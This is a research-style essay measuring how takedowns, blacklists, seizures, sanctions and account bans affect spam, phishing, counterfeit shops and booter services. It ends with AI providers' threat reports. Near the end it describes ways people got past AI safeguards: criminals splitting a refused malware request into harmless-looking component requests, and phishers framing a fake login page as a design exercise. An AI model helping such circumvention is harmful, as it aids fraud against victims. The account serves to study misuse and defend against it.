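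The spam itself took longer to change. Existing .cn names still worked, and spammers kept advertising them for six weeks before switching to .ru within a single week in late January. Liu and colleagues inferred that the spammers had been using up a stockpile. The total volume of spam did not change, so the new rules had only displaced it.

Much of the fall in .cn registrations came before the registry announced the change on 11 December, and Liu and colleagues suspected that some spammers had inside knowledge. Registrations had also risen in late November, when spammers who knew about the change could have stocked up at the old price. That would have made the transition even easier.

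Spammers left .cn as soon as it became expensive and went to the next cheapest domain ending, which shows that they care about price. Raising the price of one ending therefore does little while others stay cheap. Liu and colleagues argued that a higher minimum price for all domain names would probably hold spammers back, although every honest buyer would pay it too.

### How much one registrar's cooperation achieved

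Registrars can also act against particular customers. In 2010, the registrar eNom sold over 8% of the world's domain names, and critics accused it of ignoring complaints about illegal pharmacies. One of the most visible critics was LegitScript, a company that checks whether online pharmacies are legitimate. On 21 September 2010, the two companies agreed that LegitScript would identify pharmacies that broke American law and eNom would act against them.

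eNom's method was to place a name on hold. The name stopped working, and its owner could not transfer it to another registrar. Liu and colleagues compared daily copies of the full list of working .com names and found that eNom had put 7,110 of them on hold by 28 January 2011. That is an upper limit on what the agreement achieved in .com, because eNom held some names for other reasons. On two of the eight busiest days, hardly any of the names contained words such as "pills" or "viagra".

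To measure the effect on spam, the researchers examined 14,286 .com names used in pharmacy spam between 20 September and 31 October. Only 1,223 (9%) were registered through eNom.

| What became of eNom's 1,223 pharmacy names | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On hold | 825 | 67% |
| Still active at eNom | 190 | 16% |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| No longer on the .com list | 57 | 5% |

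About 72% of eNom's names had stopped working, counting those on hold and those missing from the list. But so had 47% of the pharmacy names at other registrars, which were outside the agreement. If eNom's names would otherwise have disappeared at that same rate, the agreement removed about 300 extra names, or 2% of the sample. eNom had a reputation for inaction, so its own rate might have been lower. Even if eNom would have removed none without the agreement, the extra removals were only 6% of the sample.

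The holds also came late. eNom placed most of the 825 names on hold on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the researchers had collected them. An earlier study of the Storm botnet found that the botnet's domain names appeared in spam for less than six days on average. By the time of the holds, many of eNom's pharmacy names had probably already brought in most of their revenue.

Spammers still tried to save some domain names. RX-Promotion, an affiliate programme, moved 100 names to a registrar called Realtime between 27 and 29 October, a month after the first large round of holds. Liu and colleagues suggested that spammers rescued names they had invested in, for instance by improving their position in search results, and let the others go. That makes sense when a new name costs a few dollars and a transfer takes time and attracts attention.

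LegitScript targeted only pharmacies, so its work did not address spam for counterfeit software or watches. An effort like this needs an organisation that keeps finding spammers' new domain names, and registrars that trust its reports. It also needs the other registrars to take part, since a spammer can buy the next name from any of them.

### Why blacklists left spammers most of their income

A blacklisted domain name still works, but mail providers that subscribe to the blacklist treat messages containing the name as spam and usually put them in a junk folder. This hurts a spammer only if it reduces sales, and outsiders rarely see sales figures.

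A feud between Russian pharmacy programmes led someone to leak the sales databases of Glavmed and its sister programme SpamIt, which covered two million transactions worth $170 million over three years. SpamIt made 98% of its revenue through email. In *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (2014), Chachra, McCoy and colleagues matched about 40,000 of SpamIt's domain names to the dates when URIBL, a popular blacklist, listed them.

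They judged the blacklist by four criteria: how quickly it lists a domain name, how many it covers, how severe the penalty is, and how easily the spammer can replace the name.

| | Names on the blacklist | Names the blacklist missed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of names | 88% | 12% |
| Share of revenue | 38% | 62% |
| Average revenue per name before listing | $21 | – |
| Average revenue per name after listing | $147 | – |
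| Average revenue per name in total | about $168 | $1,900 |

URIBL listed most domain names within 48 hours, before they had earned much. The few it missed earned over ten times as much each, so its coverage was worse when measured by revenue than by number of names.

About 96% of the blacklisted names had appeared in honeypots, which are unused email addresses set up only to catch spam, but only 0.5% of the missed names had. Spammers could keep a name off the blacklist by emailing only real people.

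Such spammers probably also had better customer lists, so their domain names might have earned more than average even after being blacklisted. Complete coverage would therefore not have eliminated the 62%. Some of the advertising linked to pages on free web hosts, and those pages redirected visitors to the shop. Blacklisting a popular free host would also block its honest users' pages.

The penalty was the weakest point, because blacklisted domain names made 87% of their revenue after they were listed. Revenue peaked within two hours of listing, when many messages had already arrived, and some buyers went looking for more of them. About 20% of the sales that came through Hotmail, and 40% of those through Yahoo Mail, came from the junk folder. These customers wanted the pills and did not think they needed protection from the advertisements.

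If mail providers had completely blocked access to blacklisted names, each name would have earned only the $21 it made before listing. That would still have been a good business when names cost 10 cents, but not at the $10 that .cn names cost after 2009, because a spammer on a commission of 30 to 50% would have received only between $6 and $10.50 of the $21 and would still have had to pay for sending the messages. A heavier penalty and a higher price might have worked together where each failed alone, although spammers would then have had more reason to copy the methods that kept other names off the blacklist.

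### Demoting and seizing counterfeit shops

Sellers of fake luxury goods relied on search engines more than email. They hacked ordinary websites and filled pages on them with phrases such as "cheap Louis Vuitton" so that the pages ranked well on Google. Anyone who clicked on one of these results landed in a counterfeit shop. Researchers call these pages "doorways" and the results that lead to them "poisoned".

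Search engines could demote a doorway or attach a warning to it, and brand owners could use the courts to take over the shop's own domain name. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) measured both in *Search + Seizure*. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, they collected the top 100 Google results for 100 search terms in each of 16 groups, most covering a single brand. They found 27,000 doorways leading to 7,484 shops, and traced more than half of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. In the five worst-affected groups, 31% to 42% of the results were poisoned at the peak.

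They also estimated sales from order numbers. Each shop numbered its orders in sequence, so two test orders placed a week apart showed how many others had come in between. That count is an upper limit on sales because shops assigned the number before the customer paid.

Demoting sites in search results could work. One of the largest campaigns, which Wang and colleagues named KEY, lost most of its places in the top 100 results in December 2013. Orders at its shops slowed soon afterwards, and the shops then stopped processing payments. Google had demoted many of the campaign's doorways and labelled half of the rest as hacked, but the researchers could not tell whether this stopped the campaign or it gave up for other reasons.

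Partial demotion in search results was not enough. In March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top 10 but hundreds lower down in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. A search engine might have to push such pages beyond the top 100, where very few people look.

The warnings and seizures did worse on the criteria that Chachra and colleagues had used for blacklists.

| | Google's "hacked" label | Seizure of the shop's name |
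|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13 to 32 days on average | 48 to 68 days on average |
| Coverage | 2.5% of poisoned results | 3.9% of shops |
| Penalty | A warning that shoppers can click past | The address stops leading to the shop |
| Replacement | Another hacked site | A new name for a few dollars |

The labels covered few results partly because Google's policy was to label only a website's front page, while the poisoned pages were usually deeper in the site. Labelling every page on the same sites would have covered about 50% more results, but the labels would still have covered under 4% of the total.

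The 3.9% for seizures is a minimum. In a note on an updated version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say they do not expect their method to find every seized name. Court documents listed almost 40,000 names that two firms had seized for brand owners over about two years. But a seizure cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain name. To save on legal fees, brand owners usually collected hundreds or thousands of names for one court case, which gave each shop more time to trade.

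For 187 of the 290 seized shops that the researchers observed, the sellers redirected visitors to a new shop. This took about one week on average for shops seized by one of the law firms and about two weeks for those seized by the other. Brand owners later seized 81 of the replacements. When a British shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes lost its domain name on 9 February 2014, the campaign behind it redirected its doorways within 24 hours. Orders at that shop dropped, but sales at the campaign's other shops continued as usual.

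Some sellers changed domain names before a court seized the old ones. A shop selling fake Chanel bags had already moved to a second name when it lost the first on 11 July. In July and August it had about 93,500 visits and roughly one order for every 151 visits, or about 620 orders. A fake handbag that sold for $250 might cost $20 to make, so a domain name that lasts two months is one of the smallest expenses in the business.

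The doorways were more valuable than the shops because they brought in the customers and could point to any shop. Brand owners seldom seized them, since most were hacked sites belonging to innocent people. Wang and colleagues recommended acting against all of a campaign's doorways and shops at once. Nobody tried this during their study, so its effect is unknown.

### Where spammers buy names today

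Spammers can still choose from many registrars. The Cybercrime Information Center, run by the consultancy Interisle, combines three blacklists to count the domain names in spam. Its *Spam Activity* (2026) counted 3.56 million names for March to May 2026, spread over more than 2,500 registrars.

A few registrars account for much of the spam. NameSilo, Dynadot and Spaceship each had over 400,000 spam domain names, together about a third of the total. Smaller registrars can depend much more heavily on spammers. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity in Domain Registrars* (2026) found spam reports for 54% of the names at NameMart, compared with 0.3% at GoDaddy, the largest registrar.

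The ranking of registrars by spam names changes quickly. According to the Cybercrime Information Center, Gname had the most in the winter of 2025–26, with 506,000, but its count fell 62% to 193,000 by spring. Over the same period, Spaceship's count rose from 79,000 to 404,000, and the overall total rose by 7%. This resembles the move from .cn to .ru, but nobody has shown that the same spammers were involved or that Gname had tightened its rules. A discount at another registrar could produce the same pattern. The counts also include an odd jump at MarkMonitor, a brand-protection company, from 206 spam names to 40,149.

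Low prices are still part of the explanation. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026) found that people registered 85 million names under generic endings such as .com and .shop in 2025, and that blacklists had already listed 8.5 million of them for spam, phishing or other abuse. Five registrars had sold half of the blacklisted names. Some names cost as little as 49 cents. The report cites a study that linked each dollar off the price to 49% more malicious registrations. This helps explain where abusers buy names, but it doesn't show how far total abuse would fall if every registrar raised its prices, because some of the increase may have come from abusers switching from more expensive endings.

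Individual companies can change. Critics singled out the registrar eNom in 2010, but it now belongs to Tucows, a group with relatively little abuse, and spammers buy from other companies. In 2025, blacklists listed only 3% of the new names sold by Tucows' registrars, against 10% across the market.

### Have new duties for registrars reduced the total?

ICANN, the non-profit that oversees generic domain endings such as .com, has tried to bind all registrars of those domains with one rule. Since April 2024, its contracts have required registrars to act when they receive solid evidence that a domain name is being used for phishing, malware or a botnet. Spam counts only if it is used to deliver one of these, so the rule does not cover an email that merely advertises fake handbags.

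The available counts do not show a lasting fall.

| Quarter | Domain names in spam |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 4.69 million |
| March to May 2025 | 4.40 million |
| June to August 2025 | 3.98 million |
| September to November 2025 | about 5.2 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 3.32 million |
| March to May 2026 | 3.56 million |

The first two figures come from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity* (2025) for spring 2025, and the third comes from its summer edition. The autumn figure is an estimate calculated from the 36% drop that followed. All six quarters come after the new duties began, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) found 7.3 million bulk-bought domain names in attacks of all kinds, 177% more than a year earlier. If the duties did reduce bulk buying, other factors more than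 offset the reduction.

It is unclear even whether the number of malicious domain names has recently risen or fallen. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) reported a third fewer malicious or suspicious names between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the previous six months. But its monthly count more than tripled during the later period, from about 196,000 to 650,000, while the Cybercrime Information Center's total fell from autumn to winter. Spamhaus is one of the Center's three sources, but the two count different things. Spamhaus had also begun to receive more data on fraudulent text messages from American phone companies, which raised its count for at least one top-level domain.

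The number of domain names spammers use is not a good measure of harm. A registrar that suspends names faster forces spammers to buy more of them, so the count can rise because enforcement has improved. The volume of spam delivered, or the sales it produced, would be more informative. Researchers had sales data for SpamIt only because of a leak.

The evidence is better on whether registrars act. Rose and Aaron examined .loan and .pink, where most of the names appeared to belong to criminals, and .gift, a small domain ending with no history of abuse. By September 2025, registrars and registries had removed about 7% of the blacklisted names in .loan, 16% in .pink and 9% in .gift. Starting from the blacklisted names, the researchers also found almost 41,000 others that appeared to belong to the same buyers, based on matching patterns, registration times and servers, and none of these had been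 suspended.

These figures may overstate how idle registrars are, because a blacklist entry might not be the solid evidence that the contracts require. On an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026) compared Interisle's reliance on blacklists to hearsay, and argued that an entry should only prompt a closer look at what someone has done with the name. That objection is stronger for a single name whose owner may be innocent than for long runs of numbered names such as 22238.pink and 22253.pink, which no ordinary business would want.

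In January 2026, ICANN began work on a rule for such groups of names. A registrar that found one malicious name would have to check others linked to it, for example through the same account or payment card. Spamhaus supports the idea but expects trouble with resellers, because a registrar that sells through them may know very little about the final buyer. Registrars would also have to act quickly, since RX-Promotion moved its 100 names out of eNom's reach in three days.

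## Do takedowns wear down phishing and other criminal services?

Phishers need much less from their suppliers than spam pharmacies do. A phisher only has to keep a fake login page online until some people have typed in their passwords, which can happen within hours. Phishers also don't need a merchant account, because they take the money straight from their victims' bank accounts.

Closing merchant accounts therefore does nothing to stop phishing, and a host that removes a phishing page after a day may act too late to protect most of its victims. Banks have nevertheless relied heavily on takedowns. They usually hire specialist firms to find the pages and ask hosts and registrars to remove them.

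### How long a phishing site lasts

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed sites reported to PhishTank over eight weeks and tested each one twice an hour. Hosts often replace a phishing page with a generic advertisement, so the researchers compared each copy with the previous one to detect such changes. After merging duplicate reports, they were left with 1,695 ordinary phishing sites that still worked when first checked.

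These sites lasted 62 hours on average, but half were gone within 20 hours. One stayed up for more than 17 weeks. The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This pattern arises when an outcome depends on several independent conditions. For a phishing site to disappear, somebody has to notice it, find the right company and persuade that company to act.

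With time in hours, the bell curve for ordinary sites had a mean (μ) of 3.01 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1.47, which gives

median lifetime = e^μ ≈ 20 hours

average lifetime = e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 60 hours.

The same curve implies that about 7% of sites lasted more than a week and accounted for about half of phishing sites' total time online. Finding these forgotten sites would therefore reduce that total far more than removing every site an hour sooner.

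How long a phishing site stays online is only a rough guide to the harm it does. Moore, Clayton and Stern found in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* that phishers sent most of their spam around the time a site appeared, so the first day probably matters more than the fifth week. But some old sites kept getting responses. A fake PayPal page on the Niger Water Basin Authority's website collected them steadily for a month and a half.

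Moore and Clayton counted how many people reached the page shown after someone submits personal details, using visitor statistics that some hacked websites had left public. They also found 414 sets of details that phishers had stored carelessly, and about half were obvious fakes. From these two sources, they estimated that a typical phishing site caught 18 real victims if it lasted one day and 8 more for each further day.

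An average site would then catch about 30 people. The research firm Gartner estimated the loss at $572 per victim, or about $17,000 per site. A host that removed the site after one day would spare 12 of the 30, but the other 18 would still lose about $10,000 in total. These figures are rough because only 20 sites had usable daily statistics. Still, a phisher who uses free web space or a hacked server can afford to lose a site every day.

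### How one gang outlasted removals

About half of the reports to PhishTank in those eight weeks concerned a single group, known as the rock-phish gang. It bought meaningless domain names, such as lof80.info, and pointed them at hijacked computers, which passed visitors on to a hidden server that held up to 20 fake bank sites at a time.

When an internet provider disconnected one of the hijacked computers, the gang pointed its domain names to another. New machines tended to appear on the same days that old ones disappeared (a correlation of 0.74), so the gang had probably automated the replacement. Only a registrar could stop a domain name from working, but registrars saw just a meaningless name, not the fake bank page. The number of names removed each day had almost no relation to the number of machines removed, so registrars and internet providers seem to have acted separately.

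The gang's domain names lasted 95 hours on average. Their median lifetime was 55 hours, nearly three times that of ordinary sites. During the study, the gang also began to use "fast flux", which spreads each name over several hijacked machines and constantly replaces those machines. The gang used 4,287 internet addresses in the eight weeks, and its fast-flux names lasted 196 hours on average.

Phishers also gained time by moving to companies that had not dealt with them before. Phishing sites began to appear on alice.it, an Italian free web host, in April 2007. The host removed none of them until early May, but acted much faster after that. Domain names ending in .hk and .cn also lasted longest in the first month that the gang used them. Having to move is normally a setback for an abuser, but a phisher who moves to an inexperienced supplier may benefit until the supplier learns what to do.

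### Sites that the takedown firm never heard about

Hosts often acted quickly once asked. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), Moore and Clayton examined fake sites imitating two brands owned by one online company. They had reports from several sources, so they could separate the sites the company knew about from those it had missed.

| Where phishers put the fake site | Average lifetime if the company knew | Average lifetime if it did not |
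|---|---|---|
| Free web space | 4.3 hours (240 sites) | 114.7 hours (155 sites) |
| Hacked machines | 3.5 hours (105 sites) | 103.8 hours (88 sites) |

The gap of about 100 hours on both kinds of hosting suggests that asking for removal matters a great deal, though some of the gap may come from differences between the sites. A page that few people visit is easier for the company to miss and attracts fewer complaints from others.

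Takedown firms made the gaps worse by not sharing their lists of phishing pages with one another. A firm that found a page imitating another firm's client bank did not tell that firm, which could not act unless it found the page itself. Moore and Clayton studied lists from two large firms in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). Moore told Harvard Magazine that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the firm under contract to the bank (*Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*).

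Clayton reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* that phishing sites lasted about five days longer if the firm responsible for removing them never learned of them, and two days longer if it learned of them late. Using their earlier estimate of victims per day, the researchers calculated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The figure depends on the accuracy of that estimate, but it covers only two of the firms in the business.

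Moore and Clayton wanted the takedown firms to share their lists, as antivirus companies had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown firm Cyveillance, objected in a comment under the post. He argued that finding phishing pages quickly takes expensive staff and technology, and that the best firms would leave the market if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. Another reader suggested a shared service paid for by the industry, similar to a credit reference agency. That would partly answer Olson's objection, because firms could be paid for what they found. The banks were best placed to insist on an arrangement like this because they paid the firms and bore much of the loss.

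### Why some illegal sites stayed up for weeks

Moore and Clayton also compared phishing with other kinds of illegal site. A median of zero in their data means more than half the sites were gone before the researchers could check them.

| Type of site | Number | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the company | 105 | 3.5 hours | 0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | 314 | 4 days | 1 day |
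| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Recruitment of money mules | 67 | 13 days | 8 days |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 30 days | 12 days |
| Pharmacies on a fast-flux network | 82 | 57 days | 59 days |

The two fast-flux rows are the most useful comparison because the pharmacies and phishing sites were hosted the same way. The pharmacies' domain names lasted 14 times longer than the phishers'. Banks were pressing to have the phishing sites removed, while Moore and Clayton found no sign that anyone was trying to remove the pharmacies.

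The complainant's persistence seems to have mattered more than the law. Hosts removed phishing sites fastest, although courts almost never ordered them to. Banks and their takedown firms wrote directly to the host, whatever country it was in. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, but sites that carried them stayed up for a month on average. The Internet Watch Foundation, which takes reports of such images in Britain, contacted British hosts directly and expected removal within about two days. For a site in another country, it told that country's police or hotline and took no further action. Police might delay removal to collect evidence, or lack the staff to deal with the report.

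Banks were less active against mule recruiters. A money mule receives stolen money and sends it on, usually by a method the bank cannot reverse, so mules are probably harder for a phisher to replace than a web page. But any bank that removed a recruitment site would share the benefit with its competitors, and Moore and Clayton found that banks left the job to volunteers. Moore and Clayton thought the banks' internal controls were working at least to some extent, because a stolen password is worth much less if the thief cannot get the money out.

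### What police raids did to booters

A booter sells denial-of-service attacks to the public, so it has to be easy for customers to find. That gives police and intermediaries more to aim at than a phishing gang, which can work alone. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of several interventions. Its main data came from decoy machines (honeypots) that posed as the badly configured servers booters use to bounce traffic at a victim. The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and the time of year, and looked for periods when the count fell well below the model's prediction.

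| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues first looked for falls in attacks and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia, where booter users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

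The longest-lasting effect came from an intermediary, HackForums, a large hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. After a phone call with an FBI agent, its owner closed the booter section and banned the advertisements. Customers then had trouble finding any booter, whereas after the Webstresser takedown they could go to a competitor. A rival forum opened a few months later, but it had fewer than 800 members when it closed in 2018.

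Payment companies also did some damage to booters. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a booter whose customers could no longer pay through PayPal. Only 11% of those who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, which is close to Savage's estimate that pharmacies unable to take cards kept about a tenth of their sales. Yet vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators. A booter has no stock to buy or ship, so it can survive a loss of income that would ruin a pharmacy.

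The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The operation reduced attacks for ten weeks and left customers more dependent on a single supplier, which police could in theory have targeted next.

### Why the second wave of seizures did so little

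The police operation that Vu and colleagues studied came in two waves, five months apart.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new name to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Fell for up to six weeks | No clear change |

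Adjusted for trend and season, the regression results imply a December fall of about 40% at two honeypot networks, 16% in a security company's records of similar attacks, and 13% in booters' own published totals. None of the four datasets shows a statistically significant change for May.

Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had also lost a domain name in December, so their operators had already shown they would rebuild. Many of the less committed operators had left. One put his booter's source code up for sale, and another advertised for freelance programming work. The operators who stayed were also better prepared. They reopened faster once they had a new name, and American registrars had supplied 69% of the names seized in May, down from 88% in December.

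May was a smaller operation, though, and no seasonal dip added to its effect, so these two waves alone don't show that each new raid achieves less than the last. Both waves also missed two large booters that together claimed more than half of all attacks. New, smaller booters accounted for the recovery after December, and the two large ones did not absorb the seized sites' customers.

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried to make customers suspicious by setting up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded quickly. But more HackForums members now worried about arrest, whereas five years earlier they had mostly mocked the police's lack of skill. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that short disruptions are still worthwhile at busy times such as school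 holidays, and that it would be a success if booters stopped being a casual tool for teenagers and served only committed criminals.

Some booters have survived years of takedowns. American authorities seized a domain name linked to NightmareStresser in 2022, but in April 2026 the site was still advertising itself as the "longest-running" service of its kind. The US Justice Department seized it again that September, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). Security researchers had estimated that it had more than 550,000 users.

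The number of attacks may also have become a poorer measure of harm. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that police action has had some effect on the number of attacks, but that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers have made attacks more intense.

### Phishing kits sold by subscription

Phishers can now subscribe to ready-made services, much as booter customers do. These services supply fake login pages and the servers behind them, and many also capture the one-time codes that confirm a login. One operator may serve hundreds of phishers, so shutting one down should disrupt more phishing than removing a single page.

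RaccoonO365 sold a kit that imitated Microsoft's login pages. In September 2025, Microsoft used an American court order to seize 338 of the service's websites. It had already tried this civil tactic against people selling stolen access to its AI models. Cloudflare, whose network had shielded the phishing pages, disabled the service's domains and accounts together instead of handling complaints one at a time. Microsoft said that customers of the kit had stolen at least 5,000 passwords in 94 countries since July 2024, and that the operators had received at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

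By Levchenko and colleagues' measure of harm, losing the domain names was a minor loss. Replacing all 338 at $10 each would cost about $3,400, or 3% of the payments Microsoft had traced. The operators stood to lose more from the interruption, because subscribers who could not use the kit might buy a different one. That would hurt RaccoonO365 without reducing phishing. An arrest is harder to recover from, and in December 2025 Nigerian police arrested a man they described as the kit's developer.

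### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

Governments have also tried to isolate hosts that ignore complaints by imposing sanctions, which prohibit people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with a named firm. Network operators and payment companies there must then drop the host, as two companies did voluntarily with McColo.

The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host, on 1 July 2025. According to the US Treasury, Aeza's managers responded by rebranding and moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, to hide the connection with the old name. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, 20 weeks after it sanctioned Aeza. On the same day, the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land.

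Stark Industries, a hosting provider that the European Union sanctioned in May 2025, had even more time to prepare. Krebs on Security reported that news of the sanctions had leaked beforehand and that the company's network had passed to businesses with new names.

A host can change its company name cheaply, so it can easily escape sanctions that apply only to its name. Internet addresses are easier to trace because networks must publicly announce which ones they carry, so investigators can follow a host that takes its old addresses to a new company. To make rebranding expensive, governments would have to add the new company to the sanctions list within days, and network operators would have to stop carrying the addresses whatever name the host used.

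### AI website builders as free hosts

AI website builders have given phishers a new kind of free web space. The user describes a site in ordinary language, and the builder writes the code and puts the site online. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported in August 2025 that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious links to sites made with one such builder, Lovable, every month since February.

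The number of separate phishing sites may have been much smaller than Proofpoint's count. In 2007 the rock-phish gang put a different link in each email, and Moore and Clayton found that 18,680 reports about the gang covered 421 domain names. Proofpoint's count shows that phishers used Lovable heavily, but not how many pages they built or how many people fell for them.

Lovable took down a group of several hundred phishing sites in the week that Proofpoint reported its findings. In July, it had also introduced a check for malicious requests while a user is building a site and a daily scan of published sites.

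Checking a page while it is being built could be much more valuable than a daily scan, because it can stop the page before anyone visits it. A daily scan can leave a page up for almost 24 hours, long enough to trick about 18 people at the rate Moore and Clayton estimated in 2007. An AI builder can also check what the user asked for, whereas an ordinary web host sees only the finished page. But a phisher can describe a fake login page as a design exercise, or add the bank's name and logo afterwards. Someone whom Lovable refuses can still make the page with another tool and host it on a hacked server.

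## Can AI companies stop misuse by closing accounts and checking customers?

API providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can read what customers ask for and what the model returns. Banks and web hosts never saw spammers' activity in such detail. Both companies have used this access to find hackers, scammers and propagandists and close their accounts. Their published cases show that they can detect serious misuse, but seldom include what the banned customers did next. Some operations came back, and at least one carried on after the model refused to help. Reserving the most dangerous capabilities for verified customers looks more promising, though much of the burden falls on honest security researchers.

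### What a provider sees and where it can step in

An API provider may see an operation's plan, drafts and accounts, whereas a spammer's bank saw a merchant's name, an amount and a business code that might be false. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims, including estimates of how much money they could take from each one at the end. Some workers also gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

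A provider can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI could not confirm how much the scammers earned, and in another case it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails that ChatGPT drafted.

A provider can first act at sign-up, by checking who a customer is and where they are. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or China, but propagandists in both countries used them through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A provider can also restrict risky capabilities to customers who pass a stricter check.

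Once a customer is using the service, software can screen each request, and the model can refuse. Both measures work best against openly harmful requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes how ChatGPT refused Russian-speaking criminals' direct requests for malware. The criminals instead asked for components, such as code that reads a browser's saved passwords or sends files to a Telegram account, and probably assembled the malware themselves.

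Investigators can connect requests that look harmless on their own. In another OpenAI case, a group of Korean-language accounts divided up their work. One account converted browser extensions, for example, while another set up VPNs. Many of the accounts were active during the same short periods, and their activity overlapped with a known hacking campaign against embassies in South Korea.

The provider can then ban the accounts and warn other companies. Anthropic also uses its findings to improve its filters, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Better filters could stop other people who try the same method, whereas closing a merchant account affects only the sellers who use it.

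The value of each step depends on how fast the abuser works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attack in which criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning the account a week later, after an investigation, would not have helped that victim, but a refusal during the attack might have. Propaganda campaigns often last for months, which gives investigators more time.

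### What the companies have reported

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. Most of the people it caught used ChatGPT to do familiar work faster, such as translating messages or fixing code. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they could not get elsewhere.

OpenAI's later reports are mostly about covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, where 1 is an operation that stays on one platform and reaches nobody new.

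| Operation | Reported | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Low 4 |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Articles and posts about African politics | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Social media posts for a Russian network | High 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | Comments and cartoons attacking US policy | 1 |
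| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Internal reports for the operators' superior | 5 |

The June entry comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the August entry comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The rating for Dark Clark comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

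Dark Clark spread furthest, although its Russian operators made relatively little of its content with ChatGPT. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The Burke Institute depended on ChatGPT even less. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere.

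The Fish Food case suggests that a post's reach depends more on the account's followers than on its text. One prompt produced seven posts, and six different X accounts published six of them. The most popular post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Followers take much longer to replace than a chatbot, so a social media company that closes a large account probably does a propagandist more harm than OpenAI can.

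Hackers now depend on models much more. Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of its hacking cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack. One group, whose methods matched those of the Russian state hacking team Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to register domain names, send phishing emails and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. These cases suggest that losing access could now interrupt an attack, whereas in OpenAI's 2025 cases it would mostly have slowed some administrative work. However, Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

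### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

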